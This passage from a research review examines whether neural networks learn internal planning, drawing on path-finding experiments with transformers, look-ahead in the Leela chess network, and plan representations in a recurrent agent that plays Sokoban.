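2. Gradient descent learns the simple rule quickly, and after that the later words teach the model nothing about planning.
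3. The first word still requires a plan, but on its own it gives too little information for the model to learn how to make one.

The test uses a graph with several arms extending from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to that node. The only choice is which arm to take at the first step. Tracing back from the end node identifies the correct arm, because only one path leads from there to the centre.

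Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, learned their 200,000 training examples but did no better than chance on new graphs. Their accuracy was about 49 percent with two arms and 8 to 10 percent with ten. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tested the models by supplying the first node of a randomly chosen arm. On graphs of up to ten arms, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 95 percent of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. They had learned only to look up the next connection. When the models wrote the path backwards, so that no step required a choice, accuracy on these graphs rose to at least 96 percent.

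Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to the number of operations a model must get right at once. If tracing the arm takes five operations and each has ten candidates, there are 100,000 combinations, and only the correct one reliably predicts the first node. A nearly correct combination does not improve the prediction, so gradient descent has no gradient to follow towards the correct one.

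They also trained models to predict the whole path without seeing any of it. With this training, GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer, solved four of six graph shapes almost perfectly but failed completely on the other two. Mamba failed on all six.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, later reproduced the 50 percent result on two-armed graphs, but found that ordinary next-word training began to work on trees that branch at every step, where looking up the next connection is not enough. Results on these trees improved with more data and larger models. Training the model to predict several words at once usually worked better. On 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that requires finding values that satisfy every clause, predicting seven words ahead raised accuracy from 10 to 87 percent. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy rose only from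 60 to 65 percent.

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the original task is mainly about planning. Small changes, such as mixing arms of different lengths or sometimes placing the goal partway along an arm, made the task learnable with ordinary next-word training. These changes left the shortcut available but gave the model easier tracing problems to learn from. In another experiment, models had to match the first node of each arm with its last, which requires following connections but not choosing between arms. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved this task, and Frydenlund concludes that tracing the arm is the hard part. None of the changes worked well on larger graphs, so the results show that next-word training can teach this skill, but not that it does so efficiently.

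Other results suggest that the obstacle depends on the details of training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100 percent accuracy on every graph shape tested when the model also learns to predict its own next internal state. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), models learned to find paths when they had memorised a single graph during training instead of reading a new one in each prompt. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) argues that models can still learn simpler open-ended tasks despite the shortcut, but need much more data.

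Even success on these graphs is weak evidence of search. Huang and colleagues found that their successful models first attend to the end node and then trace the path backwards. This is look-ahead, but it doesn't require comparing the arms.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Training by reward restores the incentive to plan because the model has to continue from its own choices. If it takes a wrong first step, no correct word is supplied to put it back on course, and the attempt fails.

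In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared training on example paths with training by reward, using path-finding in a fixed network of 100 nodes. They proved that, under a simplifying assumption about what the model uses, training on example paths makes the model copy the frequencies in its data. If the training paths to a given goal went from node A to node B seven times and to node C three times, the model chooses B 70 percent of the time. For combinations of current node and goal that it never saw, its choice could be anything. Training by reward did better because the model tried new paths and learned from those that succeeded. However, the basic form of reward training kept making the model's answers less varied, even after it had solved every training problem.

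This supports the claim that reward improves planning performance, but it is not evidence that reward produces search. The simplifying assumption is that the next step depends only on the goal and the current node, and the experiments suggest that the trained models did work this way. Such a model can reach the goal by looking up the right next step for each pair of goal and current node, which is a heuristic.

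Wang and colleagues also proved that the basic method amounts to training on the model's own correct attempts when correct paths earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Each graph in Bachmann and Nagarajan's task has only one correct path, so training on correct attempts would give the model the same kind of example that failed to teach it before. The reward would help more if the model could write notes first, because it could then learn to write the path backwards before giving its answer. Much of the planning would then happen in the notes.

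### Which premises experiments can test

Two of the premises are mathematical, and the others are claims about what training does. To check the mathematical ones, one can compare the length of a search program with the length of a list of responses for a given task, and prove that ignoring walls never overestimates a distance.

| Empirical premise | Experiment that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Training favours short descriptions | Give networks a task with two solutions, one short to describe and the other with a smaller norm, and see which they learn |
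| A network can afford to search | Vary the number of layers or repeated steps, and test whether changing the value of a rejected candidate changes the choice |
| Gradient descent can find a search | Start some networks with a hand-built search and others at random, and compare what they contain after training |
| Varied problems favour search over many rules | Train on 10, 1,000 or 100,000 mazes, then test on new layouts and look for candidates inside the network |
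| Networks produce heuristics by relaxing constraints | Add an unfamiliar type of obstacle, and use patching to see whether the network relies on a distance estimate that ignores it |
| Subproblems favour a process that accepts any goal | Replace the internal representation of one goal with another, and see whether a suitable plan follows |
| Correct earlier words weaken the pressure to plan | Compare ordinary next-word training with training that hides those words or predicts several at once |

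The experiment on finding a search would distinguish between two reasons a trained network might not use search. If training preserves a hand-built search but never discovers one from a random start, search is useful but gradient descent cannot find it. If training dismantles the hand-built search and scores improve, rules were a better use of the budget, as Vendrov expected.

In the experiment on variety, every group needs the same total number of training examples. Otherwise a network trained on more mazes would also have trained on more examples, and its success on new layouts could come from better rules.

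## Look-ahead in the chess network Leela

If training ever produces internal search, chess is a likely place to find it, because people and conventional chess programs both play well by looking ahead. The most detailed evidence comes from the network inside Leela.

### A network that learned from a search

In competition, Leela combines a neural network with a tree search that explores possible continuations. The network has about 109 million parameters and 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each of its 64 positions, one per square, can draw information from all the others. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It computes a move's score from the final activations at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands.

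The training data came from an earlier Leela network playing with the search. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how this search works. It runs through the tree of continuations many times, and at each position it follows the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value the search has found after the move, P(a) is the network's own probability for it, N(a) is the number of earlier visits to it, N is the total for all moves and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A natural-looking move with a network probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.1 scores about 0.25. A sacrifice with a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.5 scores 0.7, so the search visits the sacrifice next. Given enough visits, the search can overrule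 the network's initial preference.

The policy learns to match the share of search visits each move received, so the network has to produce in one forward pass what the search computed over many evaluations. It might do this by looking ahead internally, or by learning which features of a position usually accompany the moves the search favours.

The experiments described here examine the network without the search. A bot that uses only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 in fast games on the chess website Lichess, making it far stronger than most amateurs but weaker than the best players. Training a network to imitate a search is not ideal preparation for playing without one. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the search chose the moves in the training games, so a network playing alone reaches a different mix of positions.

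### Puzzles that shallow rules miss

Many chess positions do not require look-ahead. To find some that do, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line for both sides. They also ran a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle if it met these conditions:

- The weak network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10 percent, which suggests that simple rules would not find them.
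- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 percent.
- The weak network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50 percent, so that the continuation was predictable.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 percent, remained. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece and the opponent takes it. The figure was 47 percent in the original collection. The results are strongest for puzzles of this type, and Jenner has said that the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions.

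For patching, Jenner and colleagues altered each board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 percent but barely affected the weak network. They measured effects in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. A fall of 1.5 in log odds lowers a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent.

### One puzzle through three tests

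In the puzzle introduced earlier, White's knight goes to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The altered board differs at h6, which lies between h4 and the black king on h8, so a piece there can block the mate.

Jenner and colleagues first patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, h6 mattered most because the inputs differed only there. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although no rook would arrive there until two half-moves later. In the late layers, g6 mattered most because the network computes the knight move's score partly from that square.

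The same progression appeared on average across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third half-move reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the altered squares. That effect averaged 0.55.

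If the network uses information at h4 to choose the knight move, something must carry that information to g6. Attention heads can do this because they transfer information between squares. Leela has 24 heads in each layer, and each head assigns a weight to every pair of squares. One of them, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12), often gives a large weight to the link from the third move's landing square to the first move's. In the puzzle, these squares are h4 and g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time".

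They tested the head by setting that one weight to zero. The log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together. The drop was smaller in most puzzles, so this head cannot be the only route by which later moves affect the first.

Other heads link squares that are a legal move apart for a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues identified 29 such heads for rooks, 27 for bishops and 22 for knights. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece would do after making the third move. To test this, they blocked information from leaving that move's landing square through the heads for that piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. The experiment covered only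 puzzles that continue after the third half-move, so it excluded the mate on h4.

The final test was a probe whose form imitates the link in L12H12. It takes the first move's landing square as given and scores every square y as a possible landing square for the third move. For the puzzle, the score is

score(y) = (U hᵧ) · (V h₍g6₎) + c

where hᵧ is the activation at square y, h₍g6₎ is the activation at g6, and the matrices U and V and the constant c are learned. Softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities, and the correct answer here is h4. A second probe then starts from the landing square and predicts where the piece comes from, which in this case is d4.

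Applied after layer 12, the probe identified the third move's landing square in 92 percent of unseen puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so most of the first probe's accuracy depended on what Leela had learned.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the tests to lines of five and seven half-moves and sorted puzzles by the squares where successive moves land. The mate on h4 belongs to type 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. The later moves mattered far more in some types than in others. For example, patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect in puzzles of type 11223 but almost none in type 11233. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, though better than on a random network. Seven half-moves seems to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

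The heads also specialise. L12H12 was the most important head in type 112 but mattered less elsewhere, and no single head had a strong effect in types 122 and 123. L12H12 also mattered more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more active in lines that do not.

Cruz's results suggest that L12H12, though specialised, responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. A rule tied to particular squares or to one stage of a line would not produce these responses. The head seems to serve a family of tactics that share a geometric pattern, a scope broader than one tactic but much narrower than all of chess.

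Cruz also looked for rival candidates in 609 puzzles where Leela gave two good moves about equal probability. Disrupting the landing square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other line. This is closer to search than the earlier results, because a later step in each of two candidate lines affects the choice between them.

The evidence is still limited because move probabilities sum to one, so damaging one line automatically helps its rivals. The experiment shows that later squares contribute to the scores of both moves, and that the move with the higher score tends to be chosen. By a generous definition, this is a small search, but it is not a tree search like the one that produced the training data, in which the results so far determine which line to explore next.

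In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network, BT4, also processes alternative moves largely separately. They broke the network's computation into features, small parts that often have a recognisable meaning, such as "this square holds an enemy knight". For each of the two most likely moves, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability. On average, only 7 percent of the features on either list appeared on both. When the network clearly preferred one move, the overlap was under 2 percent.

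This finding doesn't by itself favour search over heuristics. Working on several moves in parallel is a sensible way to search with a fixed number of layers, but a network with a separate set of rules for each kind of move would also show little overlap. Lin and colleagues also recovered look-ahead with their method, though in a single example.

A search like Shannon's depends heavily on the opponent's replies, but Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a reply that landed on a square of its own had a significant direct effect. Probes could still recover some information about these replies. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same thing and suggested that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz concluded that the experiments could not settle whether Leela was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

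### Whether long patterns would look the same

A commenter on the LessWrong post by Jenner and colleagues argued that pattern matching could explain all their results. A network might learn that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Patching h4 would disrupt this rule just as it would disrupt look-ahead.

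On this view, the two mechanisms handle new combinations differently. If the training data never contained a bishop blocking this kind of mate, a learned pattern would still favor the knight move, whereas look-ahead could detect the block from general information about how bishops move.

Jenner replied that the contrast is between two ends of a continuum. A rule might cover rook mates only on h4, on the whole h-file, or anywhere on the board, and might then extend to rooks trapping a queen. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms in many positions. The critic answered that wider patterns are still patterns, and that real look-ahead works even for mating combinations a player has never seen.

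In September 2024 the critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look unlike positions from ordinary games. After filtering, the set contained 1,895 problems with exactly one winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves. Leela's policy chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But overall it did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect if it were calculating. A player who had calculated a mate would be nearly certain of winning, but Leela's value output gave White about a 40 percent chance of winning in the mates that the policy solved, whatever their length, and about 30 percent in those it missed.

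The critic acknowledged that Leela might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead, but concluded that calculation could not account for much of its strength. Jenner replied that many of these problems were probably so hard that Leela had picked a natural-looking first move without finding the reason it worked. Jenner and colleagues had used the weak network to exclude such cases from their own dataset. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

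Jenner and colleagues had claimed that Leela looks ahead along a single line, not that it performs tree search, so the dispute is narrower than it first appears. In the post, Jenner described how Leela could look ahead without tree search. It might examine one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that is safe according to a rule of thumb. Jenner suspected that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but thought any such search would be specific to chess and was unlikely to have a place where a different goal could be inserted.

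The composed problems are good evidence against deep calculation but weaker evidence against short look-ahead. A mate in n moves takes 2n − 1 half-moves, so a mate in four takes seven, which is about the limit of the look-ahead Cruz could detect. Leela must choose the first move of longer mates mostly by other means. The critic's explanation for the better results on long mates was that composers tend to give short mates more surprising first moves.

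The low winning chances are a more serious problem, since the policy and value outputs share the same 15 layers. But Jenner and colleagues found that interventions on the third move's landing square and on L12H12 also reduced Leela's estimated chance of winning on their own puzzles, so look-ahead affects both outputs at least in those positions.

The critic's point about new combinations can be tested on unfamiliar boards. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* with a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer trained to copy the moves of the conventional engine Stockfish. They removed some unusual boards from its training data, such as those where one side has three queens. The network fully solved 54.7 percent of puzzles with such boards, compared with 58.8 percent of ordinary puzzles. On artificial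 boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were legal but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that another transformer without search, rated 2750 at standard chess, plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Chess skill thus carries over to modest changes, such as an extra queen, better than one would expect from memorised positions, but it declines as the board becomes more unusual. The failures do not rule out search, because a search must evaluate the positions it reaches, and a network that learned to evaluate ordinary positions may misjudge a board full of knights.

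### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues tested which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result through the policy output, a version of the logit lens method. In a tournament between these truncated networks, ratings rose from 609 after layer 0 to 1,670 after layer 13, while the full network reached 2,268.

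The full network is much stronger than its earlier layers, but it fails some puzzles that they solve. In one, White can sacrifice the queen by capturing on c8 and then force checkmate on the back rank. The probability of this move was 62 percent after layer 12 and 54 percent after layer 13, but only 29 percent in the final output. In the last layer, the probability of capturing on a7 with the queen, which leaves White in a losing position, rose from 23 to 64 percent.

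Sandmann and colleagues then gave Leela the position after each of these captures. Its value output put White's winning chances at 100 percent after the sacrifice and 0.3 percent after the other capture, compared with only 12 percent before the move. The 12 percent estimate resembles the low estimates in the composed problems, and shows that Leela can favour a winning move internally while its value output gives White a low chance of winning.

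Sandmann and colleagues call such cases forgotten puzzles. They selected them with the same kind of filter that Jenner and colleagues used, and also required that Leela find the rest of the solution once given the correct first move. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that Leela solved, so this kind of failure is common among difficult tactical positions.

One possible explanation is that look-ahead fails in these positions. To check, they repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles:

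| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|
| Patching | The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in the middle to late layers |
| Cutting one link in L12H12 | The log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles |
| Probing for the third move | Accuracy reached 79 percent, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles |

Look-ahead was therefore still working and raising the probability of the right move. It is less certain how often it was the main reason a middle layer preferred that move. Sandmann and colleagues examined the puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, other heads or simpler rules were enough to keep it there.

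The queen sacrifice shows why simpler rules are a serious possibility. The capture on c8 was already the top move after layer 3, with a probability of 49 percent, before L12H12 could affect it. Early layers generally favour captures, and this one happened to be correct. Its probability later fell to 30 percent, then doubled between layers 8 and 12. Look-ahead may help to explain this rise. In this puzzle, an early preference for captures probably supported the same move as look-ahead.

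### What overrides the right move

About 87 percent of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and 77 percent begin with a check, but in 68 percent of cases Leela plays a quiet move instead. In 63 percent of forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead after the last layer's attention step and lost its lead only in the feed-forward step that follows, where the network processes each square separately.

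Sandmann and colleagues examined which kinds of moves each layer favours, using Stockfish's hand-written measures of features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how each legal move would change a measure, then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability the layer gave it. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

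Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 29 percent and preferred a pawn capture at 36 percent. Removing White's pawn on g2, which was irrelevant to the mate, raised the probability of the mating move to 92 percent. Disabling the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. They concluded that the network had given too much weight to defence. The evidence comes from a single position, but it points to the same kind of error and was obtained by a different method.

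Sandmann and colleagues used steering to test whether the preference for safety causes the override. They added a direction to the activations at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. Adding random directions instead helped far less.

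The result supports their explanation, but look-ahead may not have regained its influence over the move in every recovered puzzle. The edit was large, at half the size of a typical activation at that layer. With it, Leela also solved 34 percent of the general-set puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Since puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and attacks, making the network more aggressive will produce some correct moves it had never calculated.

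Leela might also prefer safe moves in these positions because its training targets favoured them. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with its training settings. The right move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4 percent of puzzles, so the training target would have favoured the solution if these positions had appeared in training. They probably never appeared, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games to positions where it is wrong.

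Such a preference helps overall, since the last layer adds almost 600 points to Leela's rating even though it is also where Leela most often loses the right move. The preference is a heuristic that applies widely within chess, while look-ahead seems to matter mainly in a small set of tactical positions, which is the opposite of the common picture of narrow rules and broad search.

Look-ahead and rules about captures and safety all influence how Leela scores a move. They often support the same move, but when they conflict, the rules sometimes outweigh look-ahead. This fits a modest version of the heuristic view, in which many influences add up, but one of them represents later moves. A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that look-ahead is absent. The critic's composed problems would be more informative if someone examined Leela's middle layers on the ones it failed.

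Given enough visits, the external search can often find the forgotten solutions, but it needs more visits when it starts from the final policy than from the policy at layer 13. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final policy makes the search more efficient.

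## Planning in recurrent networks that play Sokoban

Unlike Leela, a recurrent network can reuse its layers before it acts, and theorists expected this to favour search. The most closely studied recurrent agent plays Sokoban.

### A game in which early mistakes are final

In Sokoban, a player in a small warehouse tries to push every box onto a target square. The levels in these experiments have an open area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four targets. The player can push one box at a time but cannot pull. A box in a corner therefore stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A push can also block the only passage to another box, so a player who fills the nearest target first may discover the mistake many moves later.

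Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced the agent design in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. The network has three layers that run three times before each move, which gives nine layers of computation in a row. Each run is called a tick. The network keeps its internal state from one move to the next. It learns from reward alone: 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. It has no built-in model of the game and no search program like the one that accompanies Leela in competition.

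Guez and colleagues suspected that the agent was planning because it learned from relatively few levels, did well on new ones and improved when given more time. It solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels. On harder levels, making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start improved its results by about 5 percent. A set of rules that gives better results when applied repeatedly could also produce this behavior.

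### A plan laid out on the grid

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent of this design and looked for a plan in its activations. The network's internal state has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. They trained linear probes to answer two questions about every square:

- Will the player step onto this square again, and if so, from which direction?
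- Will the player push a box off this square, and if so, in which direction?

Each answer is up, down, left, right or never. In the middle layer, a probe given only the 32 numbers for one square predicted each direction of box movement with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.93. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. A probe given the square and its eight neighbours on the raw board scored only about 0.4. The comparison favours the network slightly, because the raw-board probe had no information about the rest of the level. But it does show that the network brings information from elsewhere on the board to the square where a future push will happen.

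Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of its next ten actions. Probes for these actions did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The plan is closer to a set of directions tied to squares on the board than to a list of actions.

The map grew from tick to tick. Arrows spread forwards from boxes and backwards from targets until they met, often in several places at once. Some early routes were impossible. In one level, the first route pushed a box down a corridor, which would have stopped the player from reaching the squares it needed for the next push. A few ticks later, the arrows followed a longer route. In other levels, two boxes first had routes to the same target, and then one route switched to another target. Bush and colleagues designed these levels to make the process visible, so the examples show what the network can do but not how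 often it does it.

### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues edited the map to find out whether the agent used it. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. The agent normally took the short path. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares along the short path, and the direction for the correct first step to the start of the long path. An edit counted as a success only if the agent took the long path and solved the level.

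| Edit | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player takes the long path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, with random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, with random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits varied greatly between trials, but the trained edits did far better in every layer. After the edits, the rest of the map usually changed to match the new route.

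In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder version of the test on their own copy of the agent, using difficult levels from the standard collection. Edits to a box's direction produced the intended push 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, since the agent tended not to make pushes that would have ruined the level. Edits to the player's direction worked only 7 percent of the time, or 21 percent by the looser count. The plan seems to consist mainly of the boxes' routes, with the player's steps mostly filled in around them.

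### What extra time gains

Bush and colleagues gave the agent five extra steps (15 ticks) at the start, and over that time the map predicted its later behavior more and more accurately. They then built levels in which the obvious first push fills a target but seals off a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. Longer corridors took more time because the arrows on the map grew back from the far end, and the first push changed once they reached the entrance.

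In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without extra time and most with it. Bush and colleagues could sometimes replace the extra time with an edit that marked the entrance as a square the player would step onto, as if the arrows had already reached it. The agent then pushed the first box out of the way. This is much stronger evidence than the improved scores that extra time helps because the agent uses it to plan.

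During training, the agent also learned to give itself extra time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first five steps of a level. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of these early circles. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60 percent or more of levels. In their version of Sokoban, each step reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a four-step circle reduces it by 0.4. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a circle raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points.

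The gains are limited, however. Six waiting steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percent, and beyond 16 steps it fell slightly.

### The planning algorithm

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning process through the network's weights. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, which is a map of the whole board. Many channels turned out to have a simple meaning, such as "a box on this square will go right". The network updates these maps with kernels, small grids of weights that calculate each square's new value from its own value and those of its neighbours. The algorithm has five parts:

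1. **Storage.** Of the 96 channels in the three layers, 59 hold parts of a path. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so two boxes can have plans to cross the same square at different times.
2. **Starting points.** Kernels that detect boxes and targets switch on the first arrows next to them.
3. **Extension.** A forward kernel copies "right" one square to the right, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left. Other kernels turn corners, but they are weaker, so a path continues straight until something stops it.
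4. **Conflicts.** When a square has arrows in two directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains. This applies only to the channels for the near future.
5. **Dead ends.** Walls put negative values into the path channels. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.

Several tests support this account. Erasing the path channels' state from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing the state of only 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels that settle conflicts between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network drew a path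 through the wall.

Four more agents, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and kernels. The explanation does not yet cover how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the player slightly can change the plan.

### A small level, step by step

Suppose a box has to travel two squares right and two squares down around a pillar, with open floor outside so the player can get behind the box. The arrows show which way the player must push the box from each square on each route.

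| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Box: → or ↓ | → | ↓ |
| **Centre** | ↓ | Pillar | ↓ |
| **Bottom** | → | → | Target |

The network first switches on both arrows at the box and the two arrows that lead directly into the target, in the bottom middle and the right centre. One round of extension then completes both routes by adding the remaining four arrows. The forward kernels fill the top middle and left centre, and the backward kernels fill the top right and bottom left.

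The two arrows at the box, "down" and "right", conflict. As an invented example, suppose "down" has a value of 0.55 and "right" has 0.50, and each update raises the larger value and lowers the smaller one by the difference between them. The values become 0.60 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.30. After a third update "right" is below zero, and the player pushes the box down. Taufeeque and colleagues saw the real network resolve a level with two equally good routes in the same way. It also settled on "down", because its weights slightly favour that direction.

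If a wall replaces the bottom middle square, "down" still starts with an advantage, but its path runs down the left side, turns right at the bottom and meets the wall. The negative value spreads back through the bottom left and left centre squares to the box. If this lowers the original value of "down" by 0.20, to 0.35, "right" wins with 0.50 and the plan follows the upper route.

### Making the plan travel farther

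The same account explains a failure on large boards. The original output stage accepts only boards of the training size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next action from the last layer. With this change, the agent solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 but failed on those of 16 by 16 or larger, however long it waited.

In the path channels, the arrows fade as they spread. On a 40 by 40 board, the plan could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 90 percent of the previous value, for example, only about 21 percent would remain after 15 squares. In the later study, the researchers multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 (the figure in the detailed appendix; the main text gives 1.4). The agent then solved zigzags of up to 25 by 25. It also solved a level with a dead end at 40 by 40, where previously it had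 managed that level only at 20 by 20.

This is unusually good evidence for a proposed mechanism because it led to a repair that needed no further training. But stronger weights also preserve bad paths. When the weights were increased too much, the plan got stuck in a loop and the network could no longer back out of it.

### Whether this is search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the levels on which the agent needed more thinking time were not those on which the A* algorithm had to explore more positions.

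The later work weakens that conclusion. The network holds rival routes at the same time, as the two-route level shows, and chooses between them. It compares arrows on individual squares, and an arrow's strength depends partly on whether the path ahead is blocked. The network has no separate score for each plan, which may be why the earlier probes found none.

One experiment comes close to the test for search set out earlier, in which improving a rejected candidate changes the choice. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route when each had two squares left to fill in, but chose the shorter one when the longer had three left and the shorter had two. The choice therefore depends on the state of the candidates, but the network usually prefers short routes because they connect first, not because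 it compares lengths.

By the definition used here, this is search with a crude form of evaluation. The network generates alternatives, at least for parts of a plan, discards those that hit obstacles and keeps the strongest. It does not predict the total reward of each complete plan and pick the highest. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the agent as an example of the internal optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues described. Whether it qualifies depends on how explicit the objective has to be. The network represents the targets explicitly, but its preference for short routes is only implicit in how fast paths grow.

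Each kernel is also a simple local rule, so a defender of the bag-of-heuristics view could cite the agent as support too. But the rules build and revise a representation of future moves rather than adding up evaluations of the current position. This difference matters for the claim that networks only react to familiar features.

### What is tied to Sokoban

The goal's location is the part of the plan that can change most freely. The agent can plan towards a target on any square, and Guez and colleagues found that it lost only 3.5 percent in performance with seven boxes instead of four. When Bush and colleagues gave the agent levels with no player, it still planned routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. When they added a wall across a planned route, the route moved. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of their five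 examples. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching for better ones.

Larger and less familiar levels were much harder. With the replacement output stage and the original weights, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 221 of 486 levels from an outside collection that fit within the training size, but only 64 of 484 that were larger in both dimensions. The replacement output stage may have caused some of these failures, since it matched the original's action only 78 percent of the time on medium levels.

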